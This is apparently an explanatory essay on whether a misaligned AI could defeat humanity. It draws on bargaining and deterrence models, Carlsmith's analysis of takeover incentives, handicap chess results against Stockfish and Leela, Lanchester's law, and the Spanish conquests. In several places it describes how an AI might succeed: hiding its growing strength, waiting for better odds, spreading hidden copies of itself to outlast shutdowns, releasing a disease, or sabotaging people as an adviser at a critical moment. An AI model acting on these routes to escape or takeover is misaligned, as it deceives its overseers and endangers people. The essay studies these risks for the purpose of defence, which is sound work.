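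The deal can fail because the two sides disagree about the odds. If the AI thinks its chance is 0.6, it will want at least 0.5, while humans who think its chance is 0.2 will offer no more than 0.3. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common because benchmark scores don't translate into a probability of victory, there has been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so to see nothing to bargain about.

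A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds perfectly, if the odds are about to change. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first round also takes the second pot. The AI's chance of winning is 0.2 now and will be 0.8 in the second round. It could then get 0.7 by fighting, so humans could keep at most 0.3 of the second pot.

| What humans do now | First round | Second round | Cost of war | Total for humans |
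|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Make peace on the best possible terms | 1.0 | 0.3 | none | 1.3 |

Humans do better by striking first, even if the AI offers them the entire first pot. The AI would like to promise to take less later, but it would gain by breaking that promise once it was stronger, and nobody could hold it to the promise. If the shift in power were smaller, a deal could prevent war. With these numbers, that requires the AI's chance of winning to rise no higher than 0.6.

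Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power. AIs improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may begin to improve themselves. Some obvious compromises would also shift power. For example, an AI that agreed to an off switch would immediately become weaker.

Critics could also use the model to argue that an AI would hide its strength, although Goldstein doesn't present it that way. Humans gain from striking first only if they can see the AI's chances rising, so an AI on its way to 0.8 should try to look stuck at 0.2. But in the model, even a weak AI might attack if it is sure that people are about to delete it, because peace is then worth nothing to it and fighting with a 0.2 chance of winning is still worth 0.1. A policy of striking at the first sign of trouble could therefore stop some AIs early and provoke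 others.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes this trap as a game in which humans either trust the AI or pre-empt it, and the AI either cooperates or fights. When the AI has enough to lose by fighting, peace can be stable. When it doesn't, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would change alone) is for both to attack. An AI that expects to be attacked anyway has less to lose by fighting, so fear alone could lead to war.

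States have a related problem getting others to believe their promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't abuse a decisive strategic advantage gained through powerful AI. This looks very hard if the rivals are sure that the United States will gain the advantage and would abuse it, but more manageable if they are uncertain. An AI might benefit from the same uncertainty, since people who aren't sure that it is hostile, or that it will get much stronger, have less reason to go to war now.

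Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs with a broadly human level of power. He compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no reason to bargain with the ants. His model therefore mainly covers cases in which each side can still hurt the other.

### Deterring an AI

If people can hurt the AI, they might be able to deter it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a version of nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. The threat could delay the building of a dangerous AI, but it is designed to deter governments, which have territory and populations to lose, rather than the AI itself.

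Nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the opponent can't replace, such as its capital. An AI could keep copies of itself in several countries, so destroying one would be a small loss. Its hardware would be harder to replace, and people could threaten the chips and electricity that every copy needs to run. Lawfare suggests that nuclear arsenals may be quite hard for an advanced AI to disable, because the weapons are a primitive technology and the first ones contained no computing equipment.

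It is harder to find a target that people could hit without also hitting themselves. Goldstein notes that an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory of its own, while its datacentres may stand inside human cities. An AI might well doubt that people would bomb their own cities, especially before it had killed anyone. A threat to destroy only the remote datacentres would be more believable, but the AI could move into the others.

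Deterrence also has to offer the opponent something for holding back. The Soviet Union could expect to survive if it didn't attack. A misaligned AI could usually expect people who discovered it to delete or retrain it whether it attacked or not, so it would gain nothing by holding back. Goldstein proposes making peace more attractive by giving AIs property and contract rights, so that they profit from trade, or even by giving them a territory such as Antarctica. MIRI answers that trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking over, much as people kept horses for work only until they had cars.

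Dependence on people may deter an AI better than bombs. *Lessons from the Cold War*, a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes keeping AI unable to survive without people, for instance by building datacentres that need people to operate them. An AI that killed the people who maintained it would then fail without anyone having to decide to retaliate, so deterrence wouldn't depend on the AI believing that humans would do so. Having many copies wouldn't help the AI if they all needed the same technicians. The protection ends when AIs can physically sustain themselves without people.

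While an AI still depends on people, that dependence protects their lives better than it protects their control. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a bargain between humans and an AI. If the AI has strong bargaining power and doesn't care about people, humans end up below the model's baseline even when the AI depends on them completely.

### How easy takeover would have to be

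Much of the argument that a misaligned AI would wait assumes that waiting will eventually let it win easily. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined that assumption in a 2025 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best peaceful alternative. The AI's choice depends on how much it wants what power would bring, how likely the plan is to work, how bad failure would be, what it would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be without seizing power. Someone thinking of hacking their employer's payment system faces a similar choice.

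Carlsmith argues that classic writers on AI risk avoid most of these questions by imagining a superintelligence that can take over very easily by many different routes. Such an AI hardly has to consider the chance of failure. If training has made it unwilling to lie or kill, it can look for a route that requires neither. Even a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative would be enough reason to try.

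Whether an AI would attack depends partly on its chance of success and on what it could get peacefully. Suppose takeover is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. With a 99% chance of success, it would attack unless peace gave it more than 99% of what it wanted. With a 30% chance, it would do better not to attack if it could get half of what it wanted peacefully. If its only route to takeover involved deceiving its operators, even a fairly crude aversion to deception might stop it.

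This weakens the step from "power is useful" to "the AI will try to take over". But an AI that holds back when it has a 30% chance of winning may be waiting for 99%, so its good behaviour today doesn't tell people much about what it will do later. Whether its odds improve depends partly on what people do in the meantime, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than MIRI. He finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were very fast. By the time it arrived, somewhat weaker AIs would have spent time improving cybersecurity and testing the systems that monitor it, and rival companies' AIs would be close behind.

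His hope depends on those other AIs, whose loyalty is uncertain for the reasons that Kokotajlo and Demski gave. Carlsmith therefore describes a broader danger, which he calls global vulnerability, in which humanity stays in charge only because its AIs choose not to seek power or because people keep managing to restrict what the AIs can do. This can be true even if no single AI could beat everyone. He expects global vulnerability to be much harder to avoid than a lone all-powerful machine.

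### Temporary advantages in attack

An AI that waits must eventually find a moment when attacking is easier than defending. Military theorists call the relative ease of the two the offence–defence balance. Some people find the history of war reassuring. Weapons have improved enormously over the centuries, but the share of the world's population that dies in conflict shows no clear long-run trend, which might mean that defences tend to catch up.

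However, death rates are a poor measure of that balance, because a quick conquest can kill few people while a deadlock between strong defences, as in the First World War, can kill millions. Changes in territory might be a better guide, and they are less comforting. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four largest human groups could have controlled in prehistory.

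A long-run average may also matter little, because an AI would need an offensive advantage only once, for long enough to take control and keep it. But that advantage would have to work against many armed states before any of them adapted. If the AI expected the advantage to be brief, it would also have to hurry, and so give up some of the patience that made it hard to catch.

Human attackers have usually had to worry that their enemies would copy a new weapon, which has given them a reason to develop a defence too. An AI might not have that worry. Because it can't catch a disease, it could release one without first developing a vaccine, as long as it no longer needed people to keep its power on.

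## Chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces

No AI has ever fought humanity, so most arguments about who would win rely on theory or comparison. In chess, people have measured how far extra material makes up for a lack of skill. The stronger player can give odds, which means starting without some of their pieces. The best chess computers now play so much better than people that a human needs a handicap to get an even game.

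Chess players use numbers to measure both material and skill. A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has no point value, because losing it means losing the game. Each side starts with 39 points. The Elo rating measures skill, and it rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. A master has a rating of about 2200, and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, had a rating of 2853 in 2023.

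The gap between two ratings gives the weaker player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%, and each further 400 points makes it roughly ten times smaller. A player rated 1100 is 2449 points below an engine rated 3549. Dividing by 400 gives about 6.12, and 10 to that power is about 1.3 million, so the player can expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games. The Elo formula is crude for gaps this large, since nobody plays enough games to check it.

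### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described trying to find out how many extra pieces an amateur rated 1100 needs to beat the chess engine Stockfish 14. The games took place on Lichess, a free chess site, with Stockfish at its highest level and taking one second per move.

| Stockfish starts without | Human's lead in material | Games | Human wins | Rating needed to do as well with equal pieces |
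|---|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | 30% | 10 | about 90% | about 3930 |
| Two bishops | 18% | at least 4 | about 50% | 3549 |
| A rook | 15% | about 50 | about 2% | about 2870 |
| A knight | 8% | a few | none | unknown |

The last column applies the Elo formula to the win rates. With an extra queen, an ordinary amateur got results that no human could get with equal pieces. The samples are small, but a 90% win rate is so far from one in a million that a few more games wouldn't change the conclusion.

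titotal's strategy was to avoid terrible mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. Trading helps the side that has more because it takes the same amount from both. At the start of a queen-odds game the human has 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. If each side loses its knights and bishops, the score is 27 to 18 and the lead is 50%. If the rooks go too, it is 17 to 8, and the human has more than twice as much. There are also fewer traps to fall into, because the engine needs pieces to set them.

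The extra rook was much less useful than its 5 points suggest. A rook starts the game stuck in a corner and usually matters most near the end, so in the opening the human is in effect playing Stockfish with equal material. By the time the rook could come into play, the engine had usually won back most of the lead. In one game, titotal saw that a knight was about to attack the king and rook at once, moved the rook to safety, and then lost it to a bishop that attacked both pieces from another direction.

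Using an advantage also takes some skill. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who was a much stronger player and played without his queen. The essay quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, the rank below grandmaster. Kaufman, then rated about 2400, could give a knight to students rated around 1800 and have an even game, which makes the knight worth 600 points at their level. Between average eight-year-olds it might be worth 50, because both will soon lose a knight by accident anyway.

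The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles thought it was pointless to discuss the details because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal answered that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, and even Stockfish, with an extra queen. Miles's reasoning would imply that Stockfish must find a brilliant plan to win without its queen, but it did not find one.

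This refutes Miles's analogy as a general rule, but it doesn't show how big a lead humanity would need. titotal thought it would have to be far more than 30%, since generals have beaten much larger armies, and secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. But humanity's lead over an AI that people discovered early could also be far more than 30%. By the same reasoning, a human-controlled AI with enough resources might beat a more intelligent rogue AI.

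### Why Stockfish was an easy opponent

In the LessWrong comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, many readers thought titotal had chosen the wrong engine. They said that Stockfish's developers had tuned it for games with equal pieces, rather than games it starts without a queen, and that it chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would find the best reply.

That assumption works well in an equal game but is a serious weakness for a player who is a queen down. Against perfect play every move loses, so the engine picks the one that loses most slowly. It won't take a small risk to set a trap that most amateurs would fall into, because it assumes its opponent will see the trap. According to one commenter, in the endgame Stockfish moves its king away to delay checkmate for as long as possible, which leaves its other pieces undefended and makes the human's job easier.

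A human grandmaster would play differently, keeping pieces on the board and making the position as confusing as possible. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, once deliberately gave up his queen in every game of an online series and still reached a rating of 2500. His opponents got a little less than full queen odds and had little time to think, but his results suggest that titotal would have struggled much more against a strong player who knew how people make mistakes. The essay acknowledged that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds for this reason.

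Several commenters suggested training an engine on the huge number of games people have played online, so that it would learn what people overlook. If they were right, such an engine should beat people whom Stockfish couldn't beat with the same handicap.

### Training an engine on human mistakes

By the end of 2024, volunteers had built a chess engine trained to play with fewer pieces than its opponent. They started from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Team member Larry Kaufman describes the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The team takes a strong existing network and generates between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which Leela, with a piece missing, plays a network trained on human games to imitate people.

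The two networks never swap colours, so the new network learns to play one side a piece down and to predict human moves for the other. When it looks ahead, it can search for positions where a person is likely to make a mistake.

At first, the engine missed its best chances because the longer an ordinary search examines a trap, the higher it rates the opponent's chance of escaping. *Search-contempt* (Ameya Joshi, 2025) fixed this by limiting how much careful thought the search attributes to the opponent. The search examines each of the opponent's positions a set number of times, estimates how likely each reply is, and freezes that estimate. It then draws the opponent's replies from the frozen estimate while it keeps improving the engine's own moves.

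Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against the same opponent. The table gives the engine's win percentage.

| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Search that assumes a fallible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, searching more eventually made the engine play worse. This is probably the most useful result in handicap chess for the wider argument, because it shows that an engine can be superhuman in an equal game and still be poor at winning from a disadvantage. A rogue AI would start at a disadvantage, so its understanding of the people it faced might matter more than its general problem-solving skill.

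Because the engine assumes a weak opponent, it sometimes makes a blunder that even a weak opponent punishes. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman (April 2025) wrote that the queen-odds version assumed its opponent would consider only 40 positions, and he thought this was the likely cause of its blunders. He added that the engine has to assume rather weak play to win without a queen.

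### Grandmasters against Leela

In May 2025 Nakamura, the world number two (McShane, 2025, *Man and machine*), played 16 games against a version of Leela that starts without a knight. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Nakamura lost 14 to 2, winning the first game, drawing two and losing thirteen, including ten in a row (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). He had meant to play only three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. Other players in the world's top 50 had done even worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win.

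Nakamura later tried again with an extra rook, but the bigger handicap helped him less than he expected. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 9.5 to 4.5, even though he moved first in eight of the fourteen games.

An extra queen, titotal's handicap, is still enough for very strong players to at least break even with Leela. Kaufman reports a survey of games from March and April 2025 that put the break-even rating, on Lichess's scale for fast games, at 2767 when Leela moved first and 2607 when it moved second. The second figure was lower because the network had trained only as the side that moves first. In December 2025 the team switched to a larger network, which Kaufman says was about 50 points stronger against other engines and seemed to gain at least as much against people. By then, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*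 (2025), a person with an extra queen had to be close to international master level to break even in fast games, which means a rating of about 2400 from the chess federation FIDE.

In the most recent large test, the chess engine Leela started without its queen and its human opponent started without a knight, which gave the human an advantage worth a little less than a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast chess players in the world, won the prize. He scored 20 to 14 after a losing first day. The runner-up lost 32 to 25, and nobody else came close. Leela often blocked the position so that its opponents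 couldn't make progress without giving back some of their advantage, and the games that people won took them more than 70 moves on average.

### What happens when people have time to think

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that games this fast prove very little because silly mistakes are too easy to make. He wanted each player to have half an hour or an hour. Kaufman replied that strong players won't play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to catch in them, but he agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in longer games.

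The team had tested this in November 2025 against players at a club in Jerusalem, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Most started with an extra rook. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321 for Leela with that handicap. In fast games against players from the world's top 50, Leela's rating with the same handicap was 2909, so time to think was worth almost 600 rating points to the humans. Leela Chess Zero adds that Leela was playing at high speed, in up to a dozen games at once on one home computer.

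Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with an engine's. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90 to 92%. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until a single serious error by its opponent made the game close. It seldom won because of one obvious blunder.

The evidence on how strong a person must be to break even comes from games with different time limits and uses different rating scales. For example, Xiong is rated over 2700 by FIDE in fast games and over 2850 on Lichess.

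| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Break-even rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 min + 30 sec | about 2600, FIDE | estimate from a few games |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 sec | about 2400, FIDE | 31 games |
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 sec | 1743, FIDE | 5 games |
| A queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 sec | about 2860, Lichess | over 400 games |
| A queen | 3 min + 2 sec | 2767, Lichess | two months of games |

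The figure for two knights is probably too low, because three of the five games were against children who were improving faster than their ratings. The Leela Chess Zero team suspects it would be nearer 2000 for established adults. The figure for one knight may be a bit high. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster and former US champion, won a slow match against Leela with an extra knight, though only by two wins to one with five draws, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

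The gap between the rook and the two knights is surprising given their usual values of 5 and 6 points. Leela Chess Zero concludes that those values apply to endgames, and that at the start of a game a rook is worth only about 4, a bishop 3.5 and a queen 8. This also explains why titotal won half the games with two extra bishops but hardly any with an extra rook. Material is worth less if it can't reach the fight in time. The same may be true of some of humanity's advantages, such as reservists who need months of training.

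titotal's extra queen would have been worth much less against Leela. If a player rated 2400 only breaks even, the Elo formula gives a player rated 1100 about one chance in 1,800 in a fast game. If slow games helped as much as they do at rook odds, the break-even rating would fall to around 1800 and the chance would rise to one in 57. This extrapolation is shaky, because the formula comes from games with equal pieces. Still, it suggests that the same lead in material could win about 90% of games against one superhuman engine and perhaps 2% against another. Most of that difference would come from how well each engine exploits mistakes, since Stockfish is at least as good in an equal game.

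### Ordinary players and larger handicaps

Leela also loses once the handicap is large enough. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* describes a version that can play with many combinations of missing pieces, up to a queen and both rooks. Across these handicaps, each additional point of missing material lowers Leela's playing strength by roughly 70 rating points. Material mattered much more in titotal's games, where an extra queen was equivalent to about 2,800 rating points, or more than 300 per point of material.

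*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares the win rates of people at different ratings for each handicap and time limit. Its author thinks the data make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing try again. Leela moves quickly, and its opponents tend to speed up too and play worse than usual. Readers added that people may give up early because the games don't affect their ratings. The author guesses that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

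Some groups also contain very few games, and one person who played more than a thousand games produced a misleading spike among players rated 1400 to 1499. Even after a 200-point correction, the break-even rating for an extra queen in fast games would be far above an ordinary club player's.

A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 normal games of chess in their life tried playing the chess engine Leela when it started without its knights and bishops. They played nine games, drew one and finally won, in about 40 minutes. They had read chess books as a child, so they knew to defend their pieces and trade when ahead. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, even a beginner could check each of its possible moves for danger. A near-beginner can therefore beat a superhuman opponent trained to exploit people, if they start far enough ahead and know to simplify the game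 by trading pieces.

Leela could still improve. It learned from an average of many people, so it doesn't adapt to individual opponents. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that it could use a player's past games to predict their mistakes, though its author expects moderate rather than huge gains. Leela's play may already be close to the limit of what skill can achieve with so few pieces.

### What chess leaves out

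A commenter under *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that the rules of chess don't allow a weak but intelligent player to hide, run away or find allies. Leela has to start every game in full view of an opponent who knows it is hostile. It also can't invent a new piece, as an AI might invent a weapon. In these respects, the chess results probably underestimate what an AI could do with a small share of the world's resources.

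Chess also gives an AI little chance to use its speed, because the players take turns and an engine that moves in a second must still wait for the human to reply. Outside chess, as another commenter noted, a fast AI could make many moves before its opponent made one. The 600 rating points that people gained from slow games are therefore a poor guide to how they would fare in a cyberattack, though perhaps a fair guide to slower contests such as building factories.

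The same readers disagreed about whether intelligence would matter more outside chess. Anybody can draw against the best AI at noughts and crosses, because the game is so small that extra skill soon stops helping. Chess leaves more room for skill and the world leaves far more, so on this argument even a modest lead in intelligence might be decisive. One of titotal's readers gave the example of strategy video games, where designers often give the computer players extra resources and good human players still beat them.

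The opposing argument is that uncertainty limits how much intelligence helps. Someone far more intelligent than a meteorologist would still find it hard to forecast the weather a year ahead, and controlling the weather might take fewer resources than predicting it. Intelligence might help over many attempts but do little for an AI with one chance to take over. Shahin Kaveh likewise objects that the world is not a chessboard. The chess argument and this objection seem right about different parts of a conflict. Software follows exact rules that an attacker can study, so hacking is fairly like chess, but the reaction of several frightened governments is more like the weather.

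Practice matters for both sides. Leela's developers could generate hundreds of thousands of training games against imitation humans, but an AI can't fight that many practice wars against humanity. It could get that much practice at persuading people, if it talked to millions of users, or at breaking into copies of common software. People also learned from their defeats, which humanity might not get the chance to do in a war with an AI. titotal needed about 50 games to win one with an extra rook, and Xiong said that many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped him.

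The prize rules banned computer help, which is sensible for a contest between a person and an engine but not for a war. Graham Laight, writing in the same thread as Whittington, pointed out that these engines can't win, or even draw, unless the human blunders. Someone with an extra queen and Stockfish's advice would hardly ever blunder, and would almost certainly beat Leela. This supports the hope of using loyal AIs for defence, though an adviser secretly helping Leela could recommend good moves for most of the game and a bad one at a critical moment.

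## What wars and conquests show about numbers and skill

Military analysts have a formula for how much skill an army needs to offset an enemy's greater numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published it in 1916, and a Russian, M. Osipov, had worked out much the same formula a year earlier. Many of the US Army's combat simulations still use modified versions of it.

### The cost of being outnumbered

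Imagine that a Red army of R soldiers meets a Blue army of B soldiers, and that everybody can see and shoot at everybody else. Each Red soldier disables r Blues a minute, and each Blue soldier disables b Reds. The two armies then shrink at these rates:

dR/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −rR

If both equations hold, the quantity rR² − bB² stays the same throughout the fight, because the changes in its two terms cancel. Red therefore wins if rR² is larger than bB² at the start. Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, an army's fighting strength is the quality of one soldier times the square of the number of soldiers. The number is squared because each extra soldier adds fire and also gives the enemy another target. An army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as good to have an even fight, and an army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as good.

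Under the same law, an army that divides its forces can lose to a much smaller one. Suppose 1,000 fighters meet 3,000 with equal weapons and training. If all of them fight at once, the smaller army is wiped out and about 2,828 of the larger one survive. If the 3,000 instead arrive in ten separate groups of 300, each group takes 300², or 90,000, off the square of the smaller army's size, which starts at 1,000,000. About 954 of the 1,000 are left after the first fight, 742 after the fifth and 316 after the tenth, by which point all 3,000 of their opponents have been destroyed.

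An army three times as large as its opponent loses only if it splits into more than nine equal groups that fight one at a time. In general, the number of groups has to exceed the square of the larger army's numerical advantage. If the world's roughly 200 countries were equally strong and fought in turn, an army about a fourteenth of their combined size could match them all. In reality, a few countries have much of the world's military strength, which helps the defenders because each of those countries would fight as a large group.

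Lanchester's square law, under which an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers, fits only some kinds of fighting. In hand-to-hand combat, or when both sides fire blindly into an area, strength grows in proportion to numbers, so an army outnumbered ten to one needs only ten times the quality. Some analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5, in which case the army needs about 32 times the quality. The law doesn't cover weapons that kill many people at once, such as machine guns and nuclear bombs. It also fails if one side kills most of the other before anyone shoots back, which is how critics expect an AI to attack.

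Lanchester's theory has also done poorly in tests. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) reports that nobody has found empirical support for it, or for the common rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Biologists who tested the square law on ants found that it fitted one set of battles but failed on fire ants. The arithmetic still helps explain why a divided majority can lose, but it can't be used to work out how clever an AI would have to be to win.

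### How well material advantages predict victory

Historical data avoid some of these problems, since they include everything that happened in a war. The American defence scholar Biddle (2006) wrote in *Military Power* that the standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting real outcomes. These measures include troops, population, energy use, steel production and military spending. If he is right, the advantages people usually list for humanity are poor evidence about who would win a war with a misaligned AI.

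His main example of bad forecasting is the 1991 Gulf War. Before the war, American analysts used computer models, historical comparisons and professional judgment to estimate US losses. The closest estimate was more than twice the real figure, the next best was six times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Some official projections were off by a factor of over 200. But these errors were about the size of US losses, and the side with more material did win, far more easily than the analysts expected.

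Biddle thinks analysts overlook how armies use their forces. Since about 1914, firepower has made it suicidal for large groups of soldiers to move in the open. Armies can cope by spreading out, hiding, keeping reserves well behind the front and sending small units forward while other troops pin the enemy down. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. They make an army hard to destroy even with much newer weapons, and without them it loses its soldiers before their numbers matter.

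Biddle tested his theory on three operations, three databases of past battles and wars, and a computer simulation. In March 1918 the Germans attacked successfully in conditions that should have favoured the defenders. In July 1944 the Allies attacked in Normandy in conditions that should have favoured the attackers, but the Germans held them. Both results match his predictions, though he grants that two such cases can't prove him right. For the simulation, he reran a 1991 tank battle, which researchers had recorded almost minute by minute, with seven changes to the weapons or tactics. The results again fitted his theory better than theories based on material.

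Biddle's work gives critics only limited support. The skill he describes is openly known, and armies have had a century to copy it, but many still can't use it because it requires painful political and social changes. A rogue AI advising such an army could explain the tactics perfectly, and the officers might still be unable to carry them out. Drones under the AI's direct control wouldn't have that problem. Biddle also left out guerrilla warfare and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which an AI might well prefer to conventional battle.

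In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010), the political scientist Michael Beckley objected that Biddle and others had overlooked wealth. He studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that the more economically developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. Once he took development into account, culture and education made no significant difference, and democracy seemed to make armies worse. Much of what looks like military skill may therefore come from having a rich, modern economy.

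The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises* reports a related view from the historian Phillips O'Brien, who thinks a state's power rests on its ability to make the most advanced equipment in very large numbers and then develop something better. Neither he nor Beckley thinks a large economy guarantees victory in a particular war. But the side with more military resources won both world wars, the wars in which industry had the most time to affect the outcome.

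Beckley's results suggest that a rogue AI with no industry of its own would be a weak opponent in any long conventional war, which gives some support to the view that humanity could defeat it. They don't support that view if the AI has built its factories before anyone knows it is hostile, as in *AI 2027*.

Past wars also give rough evidence that choosing when to attack might not be enough for an AI to win. States that start wars choose their moment too, and most presumably expect to win. But the political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started the war won only 55% of the 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. Governments are evidently quite bad at judging when to attack. An AI might be much better at it, but it would be judging a kind of war that nobody has fought.

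### Outlasting a stronger opponent

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied conflicts in which one side was much stronger and found that the weaker side won almost 30% of them. By his count, the stronger side won 88% of these wars between 1800 and 1849 but only 46% between 1950 and 1998.

His explanation depends on whether the two sides fight the same way. A direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, as in a conventional battle. An indirect approach, such as guerrilla warfare, targets the enemy's will to keep fighting. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but only 37% when they used different ones. According to an essay from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, a weaker side that avoids battle "converts survival into time and time into leverage", while the stronger side uses up money and effort without reaching a decisive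 result.

A later book by Arreguín-Toft used the theory to explain why the United States won in Afghanistan within months in 2002, when the Soviet Union had lost there after ten years. The Taliban retook the country in 2021, which made the war another case of a weaker side waiting for a stronger one to leave. That fits his general theory, but it also shows how much a count of wins and losses depends on when the outcomes are judged.

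Either an AI or its human opponents could be the weaker side. A rogue AI that people discovered early would do better to hide small copies of itself than to defend a datacentre. It could then wait for governments to tire of shutdowns that cost them money every day. Democracies have abandoned expensive wars before, but these were usually wars far from home that they could lose without endangering themselves. People who believed that the AI meant to kill them would probably endure much more.

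If the AI had already taken over, people would be the guerrillas. The dispersal Vermeer describes would help them survive, and they would know the ground. But guerrillas often win because the invader's citizens get tired of the war and its army can go home. An AI would have no voters and nowhere else to go. North Vietnam also got weapons from the Soviet Union and China, whereas a resistance against an AI that controlled every major country would have no outside supplier.

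The AI might also respond to guerrillas by attacking civilians. Arreguín-Toft counts violence against civilians as an indirect approach, like guerrilla warfare, so a strong side that uses it against guerrillas falls into the group that usually wins, strong sides that match their opponent's approach. Human armies have often held back from this for moral or political reasons that a misaligned AI might not share, though it might still hold back if it needed the civilians' labour.

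A long war helps whichever side is getting stronger. It helps people if the AI can't replace its machines as they break down, and hurts people if the AI is adding factories every month.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that an AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined, and so without almost godlike technology. He thought many people assumed otherwise, and he answered them with cases in which a few hundred men took over empires of millions.

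In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He asked for an audience with the Aztec emperor in Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people, then took the emperor hostage in his palace and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city rebelled in 1520 and he fought his way out with heavy losses, but he returned the next year and conquered it.

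Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He told the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed his retinue, held him for months while giving orders through him, and then killed him. The Spanish installed a puppet ruler, who later escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital.

Kokotajlo credits technology with part of this, though he thinks the Spanish lead was modest. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, so the soldiers fought mostly with swords. Some swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo later wrote down predictions and checked them against a long nineteenth-century history. He had expected armour to be the most important technology, but concluded that horses were. The thirteen small warships the Spanish built for the lake around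 Tenochtitlan also turned out to be extremely important and perhaps necessary.

He thinks the missing factor was experience, and the diplomatic cunning that came with it. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. The Spanish had already conquered other peoples, and Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out. But the Incas knew nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro through their defences, walked into his ambush unarmed and kept obeying their emperor after he was captured.

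No AI would have experience of conquering the world. Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence might make up for this. That is plausible, but the historical cases can't test it, because the Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. Humans facing an AI would also be better prepared than the Incas in one way, because people have been writing about machines that betray them for a hundred years.

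Local allies explain more of the Spanish conquest of Mexico than is usually recognized. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. They fought an Aztec army of 80,000 to 300,000, so the two sides may have been about equal in size. If 500 Spaniards had fought 80,000 Aztecs alone, then by Lanchester's law each Spaniard would have had to fight more than 25,000 times as well as his opponent to match them, far more than swords could explain.

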